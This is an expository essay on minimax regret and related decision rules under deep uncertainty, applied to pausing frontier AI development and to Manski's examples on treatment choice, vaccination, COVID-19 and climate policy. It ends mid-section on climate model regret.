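# Minimax regret as a decision rule for pausing or continuing frontier AI development

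## The decision and three rules for making it

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing among options when the decision-maker does not know how they will turn out and has no reliable probabilities. For each option, the decision-maker works out the most it could fall short of the choice that would prove best in hindsight, then picks the option for which that shortfall is smallest. The economist Charles Manski has studied public decisions of this kind for about twenty years. His lectures, *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023), cover tuberculosis treatment, COVID-19 drugs, income tax and climate policy.

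Frontier AI, the most capable AI systems that anyone can build at a given time, presents a similar problem. Companies and governments have to choose whether to halt, slow or continue its development without knowing how dangerous the next systems will be or how much good they would do.

### The choice in late 2026

Some of the pressure to slow down now comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories conceded that nobody can predict exactly how much automating AI research would speed up progress.

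On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run its competitor OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

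None of this amounts to a halt in development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants the industry to slow down enough to proceed safely. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spent the time on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as intended. UA.News, in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reported that Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and pointed out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company.

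Pace ranges from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (full speed), and most of these proposals fall in between. A choice between 0 and 1 is enough to show how the rules work.

### Options, states and welfare

An *option* is something the decision-maker could do, and C is the list of all options. A *state* is one complete possibility for the facts the decision-maker does not know, and S is the list of all states. *Welfare*, written w(c, s), is a number for how good the result is when the decision-maker takes option c and the true state is s.

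Anyone who knew the true state would choose the option with the highest welfare in that state. Manski gives the simplest case where this isn't possible. Option A is better in one state, option B is better in the other, and nobody knows which state is true. Maximising welfare is then logically impossible, and people can at most look for a reasonable way to choose.

Amodei thinks the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, so he objects to the way people often set up this problem, as if building AI were like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The framework can account for his objection by including precautions in the list of options. "Continue with outside evaluators" and "continue without them" are then different options, with different welfare in the same state. The list of states should cover whatever the decision-maker cannot choose and does not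 know, such as how well a given precaution works.

Before applying any rule, the decision-maker should discard dominated options. Option d dominates option c if w(d, s) is at least as high as w(c, s) in every state and strictly higher in at least one. Suppose one way of pausing yields 0 whether AI is safe or dangerous, and a more wasteful way, which leaves expensive data centres idle, yields −2 in both states. Switching from the wasteful pause to the first gains 2 in either state. This step requires no probabilities, which is why Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, can describe it as close to universally accepted even though there is so little agreement about the next step.

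Dropping dominated options first also breaks ties that remain when a rule compares only worst outcomes. Such a rule ranks a pause worth 0 in both states equal to a pause worth 0 if AI is dangerous and 3 if it is safe, but the first pause is dominated and would already have been dropped.

But dominance depends heavily on which states are listed. Continuing dominates pausing if the dangerous state is left out, and pausing dominates continuing if the safe state is. Much of the public argument about AI is between people who have each left out a different state. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that listing fewer states than the evidence warrants makes some options look dominated when they aren't. Manski calls strong beliefs without a credible foundation "incredible certitude". The paper examines whether AI systems will handle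 missing data better than people do, and does not discuss pausing AI.

### The three rules

Once the dominated options are gone, no option is best in every state. Decision theorists disagree about how to choose among those that remain, and the literature focuses mainly on three rules.

*Expected utility* needs a probability π(s) for each state. The decision-maker averages the welfare of each option over the states, using those probabilities as weights, and takes the option with the highest average:

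choose c to maximise Σₛ π(s) · w(c, s)

*Maxmin*, which many authors spell maximin, needs no probabilities. The decision-maker finds the worst outcome of each option and takes the option whose worst outcome is best:

choose c to maximise minₛ w(c, s)

*Minimax regret* needs no probabilities either. The regret of option c in state s is the welfare lost in that state by not having chosen the best available option for it. The decision-maker finds the largest regret of each option and takes the option for which this is smallest:

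choose c to minimise maxₛ [ max_d w(d, s) − w(c, s) ]

The inner term, max_d w(d, s), is the welfare of the best option d in state s. Manski reads an option's largest regret as its greatest distance from the optimum across all states. On this reading, the rule selects the option for which this distance is smallest.

### Pausing against continuing

In this example, pausing yields 0 whether AI is safe or dangerous, while continuing yields +10 if it is safe and −40 if it is dangerous. The numbers are invented and their units are arbitrary.

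| Option | Welfare if safe | Welfare if dangerous | Worst outcome | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Continue | +10 | −40 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Neither option dominates the other. The worst payoff is 0 for pausing and −40 for continuing, so maxmin favors pausing. If AI is safe, pausing yields 10 less than continuing. If AI is dangerous, continuing yields 40 less than pausing. These differences are each option's largest regret, so minimax regret also favors pausing, as long as these are the only two options.

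Expected utility requires a probability of danger, p. Continuing has an expected welfare of 10(1 − p) − 40p, or 10 − 50p, and pausing has an expected welfare of 0. The two are equal at the break-even probability, p = 0.2, so the decision-maker continues if p is below 20 percent and pauses if it is above. If she puts the danger at 10 percent, she expects a gain of 5 from continuing and therefore continues, whereas she would pause under either of the other two rules.

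The answer depends on the −40. If continuing gains G in the safe state and loses L in the dangerous one, and pausing still yields 0, the break-even probability of danger is G/(G + L). Minimax regret picks the pause whenever L is larger than G. So in a table this small, it uses no probabilities but gives the same answer as expected utility with a 50 percent chance of danger, which many people would consider far too high and some too low. This equivalence need not hold in a table with more options or states. Maxmin favors pausing more strongly, since it picks the pause for any loss above zero, however large the possible gain.

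Maxmin and minimax regret agree in the table above, but the most important difference between them is that maxmin considers the whole loss, while minimax regret counts only the part that another choice would have avoided. This matters if, as Amodei worries, a pause by some developers would leave the field to less careful ones. If AI is dangerous and most of the harm would then happen anyway, pausing might yield −35 in that state instead of 0. Maxmin would still favor pausing, because −35 is better than −40. Minimax regret would favor continuing, because the regret of continuing in the dangerous state would fall to 5, while the regret of pausing in the safe state would still be 10. The break-even probability for expected utility would rise to two thirds. Applying either rule to AI therefore requires an estimate of how much harm a pause would prevent if the danger is real, and the 0 in the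 table above assumes that it would prevent all of it.

### Wald and Savage

Maxmin as a general decision rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who set it out in his 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*. He wrote in terms of losses and minimised the largest one, which is equivalent. Robbins (1951), in a review of the book, explained the reasoning through game theory. A statistician who knows the probabilities of the states should average over them, but one who doesn't can treat Nature as an opponent trying to do as much damage as possible, and guard against that. Wald thought this attitude "perhaps not unreasonable". Robbins, however, expected most statisticians to have at least vague feelings about which states were likely, and suspected that Wald's rule would interest them little.

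Leonard Savage, also reviewing Wald's book in 1951, objected to the pessimism of looking only at the worst states and proposed comparing each option with the best one available in the same state. He claimed little originality for this. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) explains that this was because Wald had assumed that the best action in every state has a utility of 0, which makes the two rules coincide. Subtracting the best welfare in each column of the table from that column's entries gives −10 and 0 for pausing, and 0 and −40 for continuing. Applying maxmin to these adjusted numbers is equivalent to applying minimax regret to the original ones.

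Savage did not like the word "regret", which seems to have come from John Milnor. He found it "charged with emotion" and feared readers would assume that the decision-maker eventually finds out what she lost. In the technical sense, if the world pauses and AI would have been safe, the regret is 10 even if no one ever learns of it or feels sorry.

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) mentions another 1951 proposal, by Leonid Hurwicz, which scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. With weight a on the worst outcome, continuing scores 10 − 50a in the original table, so the decision-maker pauses once a exceeds 0.2. This threshold equals the break-even probability, but a measures how cautious she is, not how likely she thinks danger is.

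### What more data can and cannot settle

So far the decision-maker has had no evidence. Wald was mainly interested in decisions with data, where the decision-maker chooses a procedure that specifies what to do for each possible set of data. Regret can be defined for procedures too. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), the regret of a procedure that chooses between two medical treatments is the probability that it selects the worse one, multiplied by the welfare lost when it does.

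Suppose a free and instant safety test wrongly fails 30 percent of safe AI systems and wrongly passes 10 percent of dangerous ones, and developers continue only if a system passes. With the numbers in the table, the regret of this policy is 0.3 × 10 = 3 if AI is safe and 0.1 × 40 = 4 if AI is dangerous. Its largest regret is therefore 4, compared with 10 for pausing regardless of the test. But this calculation requires knowing both error rates, and measuring the second would require a supply of systems already known to be dangerous.

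More data will close some gaps in knowledge like this one but not others, such as the gap left when people do not answer a survey question. Suppose that 30 percent of a sample do not answer a yes-or-no question, and that 60 percent of those who do answer say yes. The people who said yes make up 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent of the sample. The true share is 42 percent if all those who did not answer would have said no, and 72 percent if they all would have said yes. The survey gives no reason to prefer any figure in that range, which is 30 points wide because 30 percent of the sample did not answer.

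Sampling error is a separate problem. It comes from chance in which people a survey reaches, and it shrinks as the survey grows. With 1,000 people sampled and 700 answers, the usual 95 percent margin on the 60 percent figure is about 3.6 points either way. With 100,000 people sampled, it is about 0.4 points. The 30-point range stays the same because 30 percent of the larger sample also did not answer.

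Economists call this *partial identification*. Data and credible assumptions narrow a quantity to a set of possible values, called the *identified set*, but collecting more data of the same kind cannot narrow it to a single value. The 30 percent in the example is realistic. Dominitz and Manski report that the main US household survey on employment had a response rate of 67.1 percent in July 2025. Election polls have much lower response rates. In one from May 2024, 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of the people approached had responded, so the data alone placed his support between 0.7 and 99.4 percent.

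A different kind of data, such as a follow-up study of the people who didn't respond, can narrow the range, and so can an assumption. In the survey example, if the share of yes answers among nonrespondents would be within 10 points of the share among respondents, the overall share lies between 57 and 63 percent. If the two groups don't differ at all, it is 60 percent. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions but make them less credible. Dominitz and Manski object that researchers routinely assume no difference because it yields a single number, when nothing in the data supports it.

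Manski connected this to the theory of choice in a paper from 2000. When even unlimited data of the available kind would leave several possibilities open, the decision-maker faces what the economist Daniel Ellsberg had called ambiguity, which means having a list of possible states with no probabilities attached. Other writers call it deep or Knightian uncertainty. The identified set supplies the list of states, and the decision-maker can apply maxmin or minimax regret to it directly. Manski regards problems of this sort as a deeper source of uncertainty than sampling error, and he notes that one of them affects every policy, because people can observe at most the results of the policy they adopted. If the AI industry continues at full speed, nobody will see what a pause begun in 2026 would have led to.

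The choice in the table depends on where the identified set for the probability of danger lies relative to the break-even figure of 20 percent. If credible evidence put the whole set below 20 percent, continuing would have higher expected welfare at every value in it, so pausing would be dominated. If the set ran from, say, 5 to 40 percent, each option would be better at some values, and more studies of the same kind would not settle the choice.

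## Treating and vaccinating against a disease that is poorly understood

A planner who chooses for a whole population can give one treatment to some people and another to the rest, an option missing from the table of pausing and continuing. Manski calls this *diversification*, which means dividing people, resources or effort among options so that no single error affects everything. His work on it, much of it about medicine, shows when minimax regret favors a mixture and how much of each option to include.

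### Two treatments for X-pox

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease, X-pox, that infects everyone in a community and kills everyone who goes untreated. Researchers have two treatments, A and B. They know that one works, but not which one, and that taking both together is fatal. Everyone needs treatment right away, so there is no time for a trial.

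Suppose the health agency gives everyone treatment A. Everyone lives if A works, and everyone dies if B works instead. Giving everyone B carries the same risk. But if the agency gives A to half the community and B to the other half, half the people survive whichever treatment works. Only the community can hedge this way, because each person takes just one treatment.

In either state the best choice would have saved everyone, so the regret of a policy is the share of people who die. Treating everyone alike has a largest regret of 100 percent. Giving B to 70 percent of people lowers the largest regret to 70 percent, which occurs if A is the cure. The even split has a regret of 50 percent in both states, and moving anyone from one treatment to the other raises the regret in one state. The even split is therefore the minimax regret choice. It is also the maxmin choice, because the best available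 outcome is the same in both states.

Manski thinks people can reasonably argue for either splitting the community evenly or treating everyone alike. With an even split, half the community is certain to die, but giving everyone the same treatment could save them all.

If the agency has probabilities, they can change the answer. Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, gave an earlier version of the example, in which experts agree that B has a 70 percent chance of being the cure. An expected-utility planner who counts survivors then gives B to everyone, because on average 70 percent of people survive, compared with 50 percent under the even split. She also accepts a 30 percent chance that nobody survives. The minimax-regret choice is still the even split, because the rule doesn't use the 70 percent figure. If that figure is credible,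 ignoring it results in an average of 20 more deaths per hundred people.

Expected utility can favor a split too, if the planner thinks that losing the last survivors is worse than losing the same number of people from a large population. For example, if she measured welfare by the logarithm of the survival rate, which falls without limit as survival approaches zero, she would give B to 70 percent of people and A to 30 percent. Manski wrote that he would probably choose a function of this general kind. People deciding for themselves would all take B, the likelier cure, and the survival of the whole community would then depend on it.

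### How large each share should be

Most choices are less symmetrical than X-pox. Suppose the planner does not know which of two treatments, a and b, is better. Let G be the largest possible gain from giving everyone b instead of a, and let D be the largest possible loss. The planner gives b to a share x of the population and a to the rest.

If b is better, the regret comes from the people who did not get it. They make up a share 1 − x of the population, so the regret is at most G(1 − x). If a is better, the regret comes from the people who got b, and it is at most Dx. The largest regret of the policy is whichever of these amounts is greater:

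largest regret = max[ G(1 − x), Dx ]

As x rises from 0 to 1, G(1 − x) falls steadily from G to 0, while Dx rises steadily from 0 to D. The greater of the two is smallest at the point where they meet:

G(1 − x) = Dx, so x = G/(G + D)

At that share, the largest regret is GD/(G + D). The largest regret is G if everyone gets treatment a and D if everyone gets treatment b. GD/(G + D) is smaller than both, because it equals G times D/(G + D) and D times G/(G + D), and both fractions are below 1. So as long as either treatment might be the better one, minimax regret assigns some people to each. In X-pox, G and D are both 100 percent, so the share is one half and the largest regret is 50 percent.

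Manski illustrates the formula with a summer program that prepares pupils for high school. Under the existing curriculum, pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four high-school grades within four years. Nobody has tried the program yet, so the average with it could be anything from 0 to 4. The program could raise the average by at most 1.3 grades or lower it by at most 2.7, so the share of pupils who should attend is 1.3/4, or 32.5 percent. Manski would revise this share each year as results came in. The regrets of some possible shares, in grades per pupil, are as follows.

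| Share of pupils in the program | Regret if the program is as good as possible | Regret if it is as bad as possible | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| 32.5% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.70 | 2.70 |

Enrolling half of the pupils is slightly worse than enrolling none, so a mixture helps only if the proportions are roughly right. Those proportions depend heavily on the bounds. It is hard to believe that a summer course could keep every pupil from finishing even one grade. If the planner can rule out an average below 2 grades, the program could lower the average by at most 0.7 grades, and the share to enroll doubles to 65 percent. A planner who uses minimax regret still has to argue about the worst case, though not about probabilities.

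Maxmin would keep every pupil out of the program under either set of bounds, because the program might do some harm. Manski calls maxmin "ultra-conservative" for this reason. He also criticizes the usual practice of keeping an existing treatment until there is strong evidence that a new one is better. This practice treats wrongly adopting something new as a worse mistake than wrongly rejecting it, and he sees no general reason to do so. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, essentially either approves a new drug without limits or keeps it off the market. Manski suggested that it could instead cap sales, and set a higher cap when the evidence for the drug is stronger.

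The share G/(G + D) is also the probability of loss, p, at which an expected-utility planner is indifferent, because the expected gain G(1 − p) then equals the expected loss Dp. With the gain of 10 and the loss of 40 from the table of pausing and continuing, the share and the probability are both 20 percent. If those figures described a new drug, a planner using minimax regret would give it to 20 percent of patients, which would reduce the largest regret from 10 to 8. An expected-utility planner would give it to every patient if she put the chance of harm at 19 percent, and to none if she put it at 21 percent.

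The derivation assumes that welfare adds up across people, so each person who moves to the better treatment brings the same gain. It assumes that the planner can divide the population, which is impossible when there is only one patient. It also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else.

Minimax regret still favors a split without the assumption that welfare adds up, though the share changes. Manski proved this for any two treatments that are each better in some state, provided that the largest regret on each side varies continuously with the share. One of these regrets rises as the share grows and the other falls, so they cross exactly once, between 0 and 1. For instance, if welfare is the logarithm of average grades, the share of pupils in the summer program falls from 32.5 to about 24.5 percent.

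The assumption that people do not affect one another matters more. It is partly false for vaccination and would be completely false for an AI catastrophe that reached everyone.

### Splitting a population or tossing a coin for it

If the agency facing X-pox tossed a coin and gave everyone the treatment that came up, each person would have a 50 percent chance of survival and half the community would survive on average, just as under the even split. But the split guarantees that half survive, while the coin toss saves either everyone or no one. Manski calls the split a *fractional rule* because it fixes the share of people who get each treatment and leaves only who gets which to chance. The coin toss is a *mixed strategy*, a term from game theory, because chance determines the shares themselves.

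Minimax regret ranks the coin toss and the split equally if the planner calculates regret before the toss, using average survival, because each then has a regret of 50 percent in either state. If she calculates it after the toss, the coin toss could have a regret of 100 percent, so the split does better. A planner who measures welfare by the logarithm of survival would prefer the split in both cases.

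This matters for decisions that can't be divided. A government that has to approve or ban something for everyone could toss a coin weighted by G/(G + D), and its maximum expected regret would be GD/(G + D), as in the formula. But the coin toss would not protect it against total loss, and that protection is the main reason to split.

### More treatments and more data

A third treatment can remove the need to split patients between A and B. Suppose researchers find a drug C that cures half of all X-pox patients, whether A or B is the treatment that works. Giving everyone C then saves as many people as the even split, so the two choices tie under minimax regret. If C cures 60 percent, giving it to everyone becomes the only minimax-regret choice, with a largest regret of 40 percent. Manski's 2005 paper contains a general example of this kind. In his lectures, he credits the economist Jörg Stoye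 with showing in 2007 that the minimax-regret choice among more than two treatments is not always "fractional", Manski's term for splitting patients among treatments. A planner should therefore look for compromise options like C before splitting patients.

Data can also remove the need to split the population between treatments. Suppose that the existing treatment cures half of patients and that welfare adds up across people. Without a trial of a new treatment, minimax regret would split the population between the two. If ten randomly chosen patients have tried the new treatment, the rule gives it to everyone when more than five recover and to no one when fewer than five do, and splits the population only when exactly five recover.

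Such a small trial makes so much difference because regret is now averaged over all the results the trial might have had. Chance variation in the ten patients' results works like the coin toss above, so the planner gains nothing by also splitting the population. Manski found this intriguing and suggested that even a small experiment might really change the problem, or that averaging over possible trials might be a less natural extension of minimax regret than it seems.

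*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2022) gives a reason to favor the second interpretation, which is that an average can hide large mistakes. A rule that loses 10 once in every ten trials and nothing otherwise has the same average regret as a rule that loses 1 every time. If the planner squares each regret before averaging, the first rule scores 10 and the second scores 1. With nonlinear regret like this, fractional rules can dominate rules that treat everyone alike, even with good trial data.

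The threshold in the ten-patient example also assumes that a large enough trial would reveal the true cure rate. Many trials would not, because the volunteers may differ from the patients who will eventually get the drug, or the trial may end before the outcomes that matter. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, describes partial identification as the usual result of studying policy with credible assumptions. Suppose that unlimited data show only that a new treatment would cure between 10 fewer and 15 more patients in every hundred. With no sampling variation to randomize the choice, minimax regret again splits the population, giving the new treatment to 15/25, or 60 percent, of patients.

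When a finite sample is combined with a range of this kind, there may be several minimax-regret rules, and they don't necessarily give everyone the same treatment. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that the case for splitting under squared regret still holds in this setting, however wide or narrow the range is.

Maxmin uses data much less. If the new treatment might be worse than the old one, a rule that adopts it after good trial results will sometimes adopt it by mistake. In the worst state, these mistakes make average welfare lower than if the planner had never adopted the new treatment. So when the old treatment's results are known, a maxmin planner keeps using it however well the trial goes.

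### Treating equals unequally

One ethical objection to splitting is that two patients who are identical in every way a doctor can observe get different drugs, and one may die as a result. Manski replies that the two were treated equally beforehand, because each had the same chance of getting each drug. He concedes that democracies usually require the treatment itself to be equal, too. For example, Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions must pay the same federal income tax. But governments also choose people at random for tax audits and jury service, and the United States used a lottery to draft men for the Vietnam War.

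Clinical trials are a closer precedent than the lotteries. Medical ethics allows doctors to assign patients at random only when they do not know which treatment is better, and Manski's planner is in the same position. He acknowledges that the lotteries were not attempts to deal with this kind of ignorance. The precedent of trials is still limited, because a typical trial for a new drug in the United States gives it to two or three thousand volunteers, while a fractional policy could cover everyone with the disease, including people who never agreed to take part.

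Manski also shows how to account for unequal treatment, by subtracting a fixed penalty from the welfare of any policy that gives people different treatments. In X-pox, the largest regret of the even split is then 50 percent plus the penalty, compared with 100 percent for treating everyone alike. The even split therefore still minimizes the largest regret unless equal treatment is worth more than the lives of half the community. Much less is at stake in the school example, where a penalty above about 0.42 grades per pupil would keep everyone out of the program.

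Splitting also leaves room for political compromise when one group wants treatment a for everyone and another wants b, since they can negotiate over the shares instead of leaving one group with nothing. Manski adds that people with different beliefs can agree on a minimax-regret policy without agreeing on any probabilities, as long as they accept the same list of possible states. Agreeing on that list may be harder than he suggests because, as in the school example, the choice can depend heavily on which bad outcomes people are willing to rule out.

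### Vaccination

Vaccinating some people also protects others, who become less likely to catch the disease from them, so the planner cannot consider each person separately. Ordinary trials measure how well a vaccine protects the people who receive it, but they provide little evidence about how well it protects everyone else. The planner needs to compare illness at many vaccination rates, and a trial measures it at only one.

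In *Vaccination with partial knowledge of external effectiveness* (2010), Manski considers a planner who wants to minimise the combined cost of illness and vaccination. She has observed one population with a previously chosen vaccination rate, and she knows the illness rate among its unvaccinated members. She also knows that this illness rate will not rise if more people get the vaccine, but as far as she knows, it might drop to zero after a few more vaccinations or not change at all. She first discards the dominated vaccination rates, a step that Medical Xpress' *How can policymakers cope with ambiguity?* (2010) also describes, and then applies maxmin or minimax regret to the rest.

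An example with invented numbers shows what these assumptions imply. Suppose the vaccine fully protects everyone who gets it. In the observed population, 20 of every 100 people were vaccinated and 30 percent of the other 80 fell ill, which makes 24 cases. If each vaccination costs a tenth as much as a case of illness, the observed policy costs the equivalent of 26 cases per 100 people, 24 from illness and 2 from vaccination.

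The planner can rule out every vaccination rate below 20. At those rates, an unvaccinated person has at least a 30 percent chance of falling ill, so each omitted vaccination saves 0.1 but adds at least 0.3 in expected illness. Above 20, the worst possibility is that further vaccinations protect only the people who get them. Each would still prevent 0.3 cases at a cost of 0.1, so under maxmin the planner vaccinates everyone, at a total cost of 10.

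Under minimax regret, the planner vaccinates 80 people. If the disease would have died out at just above 20 vaccinations, she has spent 8 when about 2 would have been enough, so her regret is 6. If instead 30 percent of the 20 unvaccinated people fall ill, and one or two more vaccinations would have stopped the disease, her regret is again about 6. Vaccinating everyone has a larger possible regret, because she would spend 10 when about 2 might have been enough.

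The planner knows that vaccinating everyone costs 10 and that the observed policy costs 26. If people did not affect one another, the planner would vaccinate everyone. Under minimax regret, the planner leaves 20 people unvaccinated because a vaccination rate between these two might cost far less than either.

The answer changes if a vaccination costs as much as 0.6 cases of illness instead of 0.1. Going from 20 vaccinations to 60 then costs 24 cases, as much as all the illness in the observed population, so the planner can discard every rate above 60. Further vaccinations might each prevent only 0.3 cases at a cost of 0.6, so the maxmin choice stays at 20. It is no lower because with fewer vaccinations everyone else might fall ill. The minimax-regret choice is about 47, where the possible waste and the possible avoidable illness are each worth 16 cases.

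| Cost of one vaccination, in cases of illness | Rates the planner can discard | Maxmin rate | Minimax-regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 0.6 | Above 60% | 20% | About 47% |

The maxmin vaccination rate drops abruptly from 100 percent to 20 percent as the cost passes 0.3, because its worst case is always that vaccination does nothing for the unvaccinated. The minimax-regret rate falls gradually and is 60 percent at that cost.

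### Policy during COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, Manski (2020) argued in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* that governments were relying on forecasts made with too much certainty. He focused on a report that a team at Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. The team compared slowing the epidemic with suppressing it and recommended suppression. Media coverage suggested that the report helped push Britain and the United States towards stricter policies. Manski objected that the team had considered only the effects on health care. It had acknowledged that suppression would cause enormous social and economic harm but had not tried to measure it, and it had not justified its assumptions about how many households would comply.

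It was also unclear how many people had caught the virus and how deadly it was, because most people had not been tested, and those who had were more likely than others to be ill. Manski and the economist Francesca Molinari made only a few assumptions, including that infection was less common among untested people than among tested people and that the tests missed a limited share of infections. Under these assumptions, between 1.7 and 61.8 percent of people in New York had caught the virus by 24 April 2020, and it had killed between 0.1 and 4.9 percent of those infected. In Illinois, between 0.4 and 52.5 percent of people had caught it.

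Manski recommended that governments diversify COVID-19 policy by randomly assigning different policies to different people or places, and shifting towards the more successful ones as evidence accumulated. This would limit the damage from any single mistaken policy and produce evidence that the forecasts lacked.

Covid-19 vaccines were available by early 2021, and *Vaccination Planning Under Uncertainty, With Application to Covid-19* (Manski, 2021) extended Manski's 2010 model to cover them. The only uncertainty in the earlier model was how vaccination affects the spread of disease. The new model adds uncertainty about how many people are still susceptible, how well the vaccine prevents illness and infectiousness, and what risks it carries. It also simplifies transmission by assuming that the disease spreads until a certain share of the population (the *herd immunity threshold*) is immune,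 and then stops.

Manski began with a single value for each unknown. He assumed a threshold of 70 percent and that 73 percent of Americans were still susceptible. He also assumed that the vaccine prevented illness in 95 percent of people and infectiousness in 80 percent, and that a case of illness cost ten times as much as a vaccination. With these values, the best vaccination rate is 73.6 percent. If a case of illness counts as 1, vaccinating everyone would cost 0.1 per person, and letting people decide for themselves would cost 0.149, given that 58 percent of Americans had told Gallup they were willing to be vaccinated.

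But Manski offered these figures only as an illustration, and several had little evidence behind them. The drug companies, for instance, had published no direct evidence of how well the vaccines prevented transmission. Small changes in the assumptions also have large effects. If the herd immunity threshold is 80 percent instead of 70 and everything else stays the same, the best vaccination rate rises from 73.6 to about 91 percent.

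Manski therefore wrote an algorithm that takes a range for each unknown. Maxmin is easy to compute because the same state is worst for every vaccination rate: the threshold, the susceptible share and the cost of vaccination are all as high as possible, and the vaccine works as badly as possible. Minimax regret is harder to compute because the state with the largest regret depends on the rate. The algorithm tries many combinations of values and records how far each vaccination rate falls short of the best one. Manski wrote that minimax regret, maxmin and expected utility all deserve consideration.

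The 2021 paper also identifies a problem with his earlier recommendation to try different policies in different places. Randomly assigning vaccination rates to groups reveals how a vaccine affects transmission only if the groups do not infect one another. Researchers once ran such an experiment with isolated Hutterite communities in Canada, but modern populations rarely contain such separate groups. In a fully connected society, the experiment would reveal nothing about the effect of vaccination rates other than the one that occurred, and a place that chose a bad policy would also harm its neighbors.

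Carbon emissions are a more extreme case. Manski points out that governments could set different rules for different households and firms, but emissions from any of them affect the whole planet's climate.

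## Cutting emissions when climate models disagree

A planner can cut any share of emissions, from none to all, but she can't apply one policy to part of the climate and another to the rest. Choosing how much to cut is hard because climate models give different estimates of how much warming a tonne of carbon causes, and several fit the historical record with none clearly the best.

### The planning problem

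Economists study this choice with *integrated assessment models*, which combine a model of the climate with a model of the world economy over a century or more. Cutting emissions (*abatement*) costs money, and failing to cut them causes damage later. The planner wants the path of yearly cuts that minimizes the total cost of abatement and damage.

Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, use a deliberately simple model of this kind. Without any policy, the world emits an amount of carbon Bₜ in year t. The planner cuts Aₜ of it, and the rest adds to a running total, Eₜ. Warming equals m × Eₜ, where m is the warming per unit of carbon. Large climate models behave roughly this way over periods from decades to a few centuries. Abatement costs ½αAₜ² and warming causes damage of ½β(mEₜ)², both as fractions of that year's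 world output. The planner minimizes

∫ ½(αAₜ² + βm²Eₜ²) e^(−δt) dt

where δ is the *discount rate*, which sets how quickly costs lose weight the further they lie in the future.

At central published estimates of α and β, cutting 10 billion tonnes of carbon in a year costs 0.6 percent of world output, and 2°C of warming costs 3.6 percent. The paper uses RCP 8.5, a high-emissions scenario, for Bₜ. It sets δ at 5 percent because the studies behind the abatement costs assumed that rate.

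On the best path, the last tonne cut in each year costs as much as all the later damage it prevents, discounted back to that year:

αAₜ = ∫ₜ^∞ βm²Eₛ e^(−δ(s−t)) ds

The value of m ranges from 1.57 to 2.44°C per trillion tonnes of carbon across the six climate models that the paper compares. Since the formula squares m, one more tonne does 2.4 times as much damage at the highest value as at the lowest, for the same total emissions.

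### Averaging the models

Climate modeling groups around the world run their models on the same emissions scenarios. When the results disagree, researchers usually average them into a single projection, which Manski and colleagues think is a mistake.

They first object that there is no good reason to give every model the same weight. Developers choose whether to enter their models in a comparison, so the models aren't a random sample, and some of them share code. Weighting models by past accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because a model that does well on one variable may do badly on another, and researchers have not shown that a model that reproduces the past climate well will also predict the future climate well.

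Averages of climate models often match the historical climate better than individual models do, but this can be a matter of algebra. Suppose one model predicts 2 degrees of warming, another predicts 4, and the true figure is 4. The models' squared errors are 4 and 0, which average 2. The average prediction of 3 has a squared error of 1, which is lower than the models' average error but worse than the second model, which was exactly right. The average prediction would beat the models' average squared error by the same margin whatever the true figure was, so its success is no evidence that averaging finds the truth.

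Policymakers need a single decision, and minimax regret can produce one from the whole set of forecasts. They do not need a single forecast, though modelers have also assumed that they do. Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, describes the 2021 paper as an argument for abandoning the averaging approach altogether.

Many climate researchers would not reject weighting altogether. *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* (Massoud, Lee and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem of "hot" models, which respond so strongly to carbon dioxide that they can bias the projections. Its method weights models using several lines of evidence, so it can reduce a hot model's influence without excluding it. Minimax regret can only include a model in the list of states or leave it out, and a hot model that is included can decide the result. The choice of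 which models to include therefore matters more when they are not weighted, and Manski and colleagues concede that nobody knows how well even the complete set of existing models covers the possibilities.

### Regret for each path and each model

The six models come from research centers in the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan. For each one, Manski and colleagues calculate the best path of emissions cuts if that model is right, and then what that path would cost if one of the other models were right instead.

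For example, if the model from China's First Institute of Oceanography (FIO) is right, the best path has a total discounted cost of 0.403. If the planner had instead trusted MIROC, the Japanese model that shows the most warming, she would have cut emissions more than she needed to, at a total cost of 0.420. Her regret is the difference, about 0.017. Each year's costs are fractions of world output, so this is like a one-time loss of 1.7 percent of a year's output.

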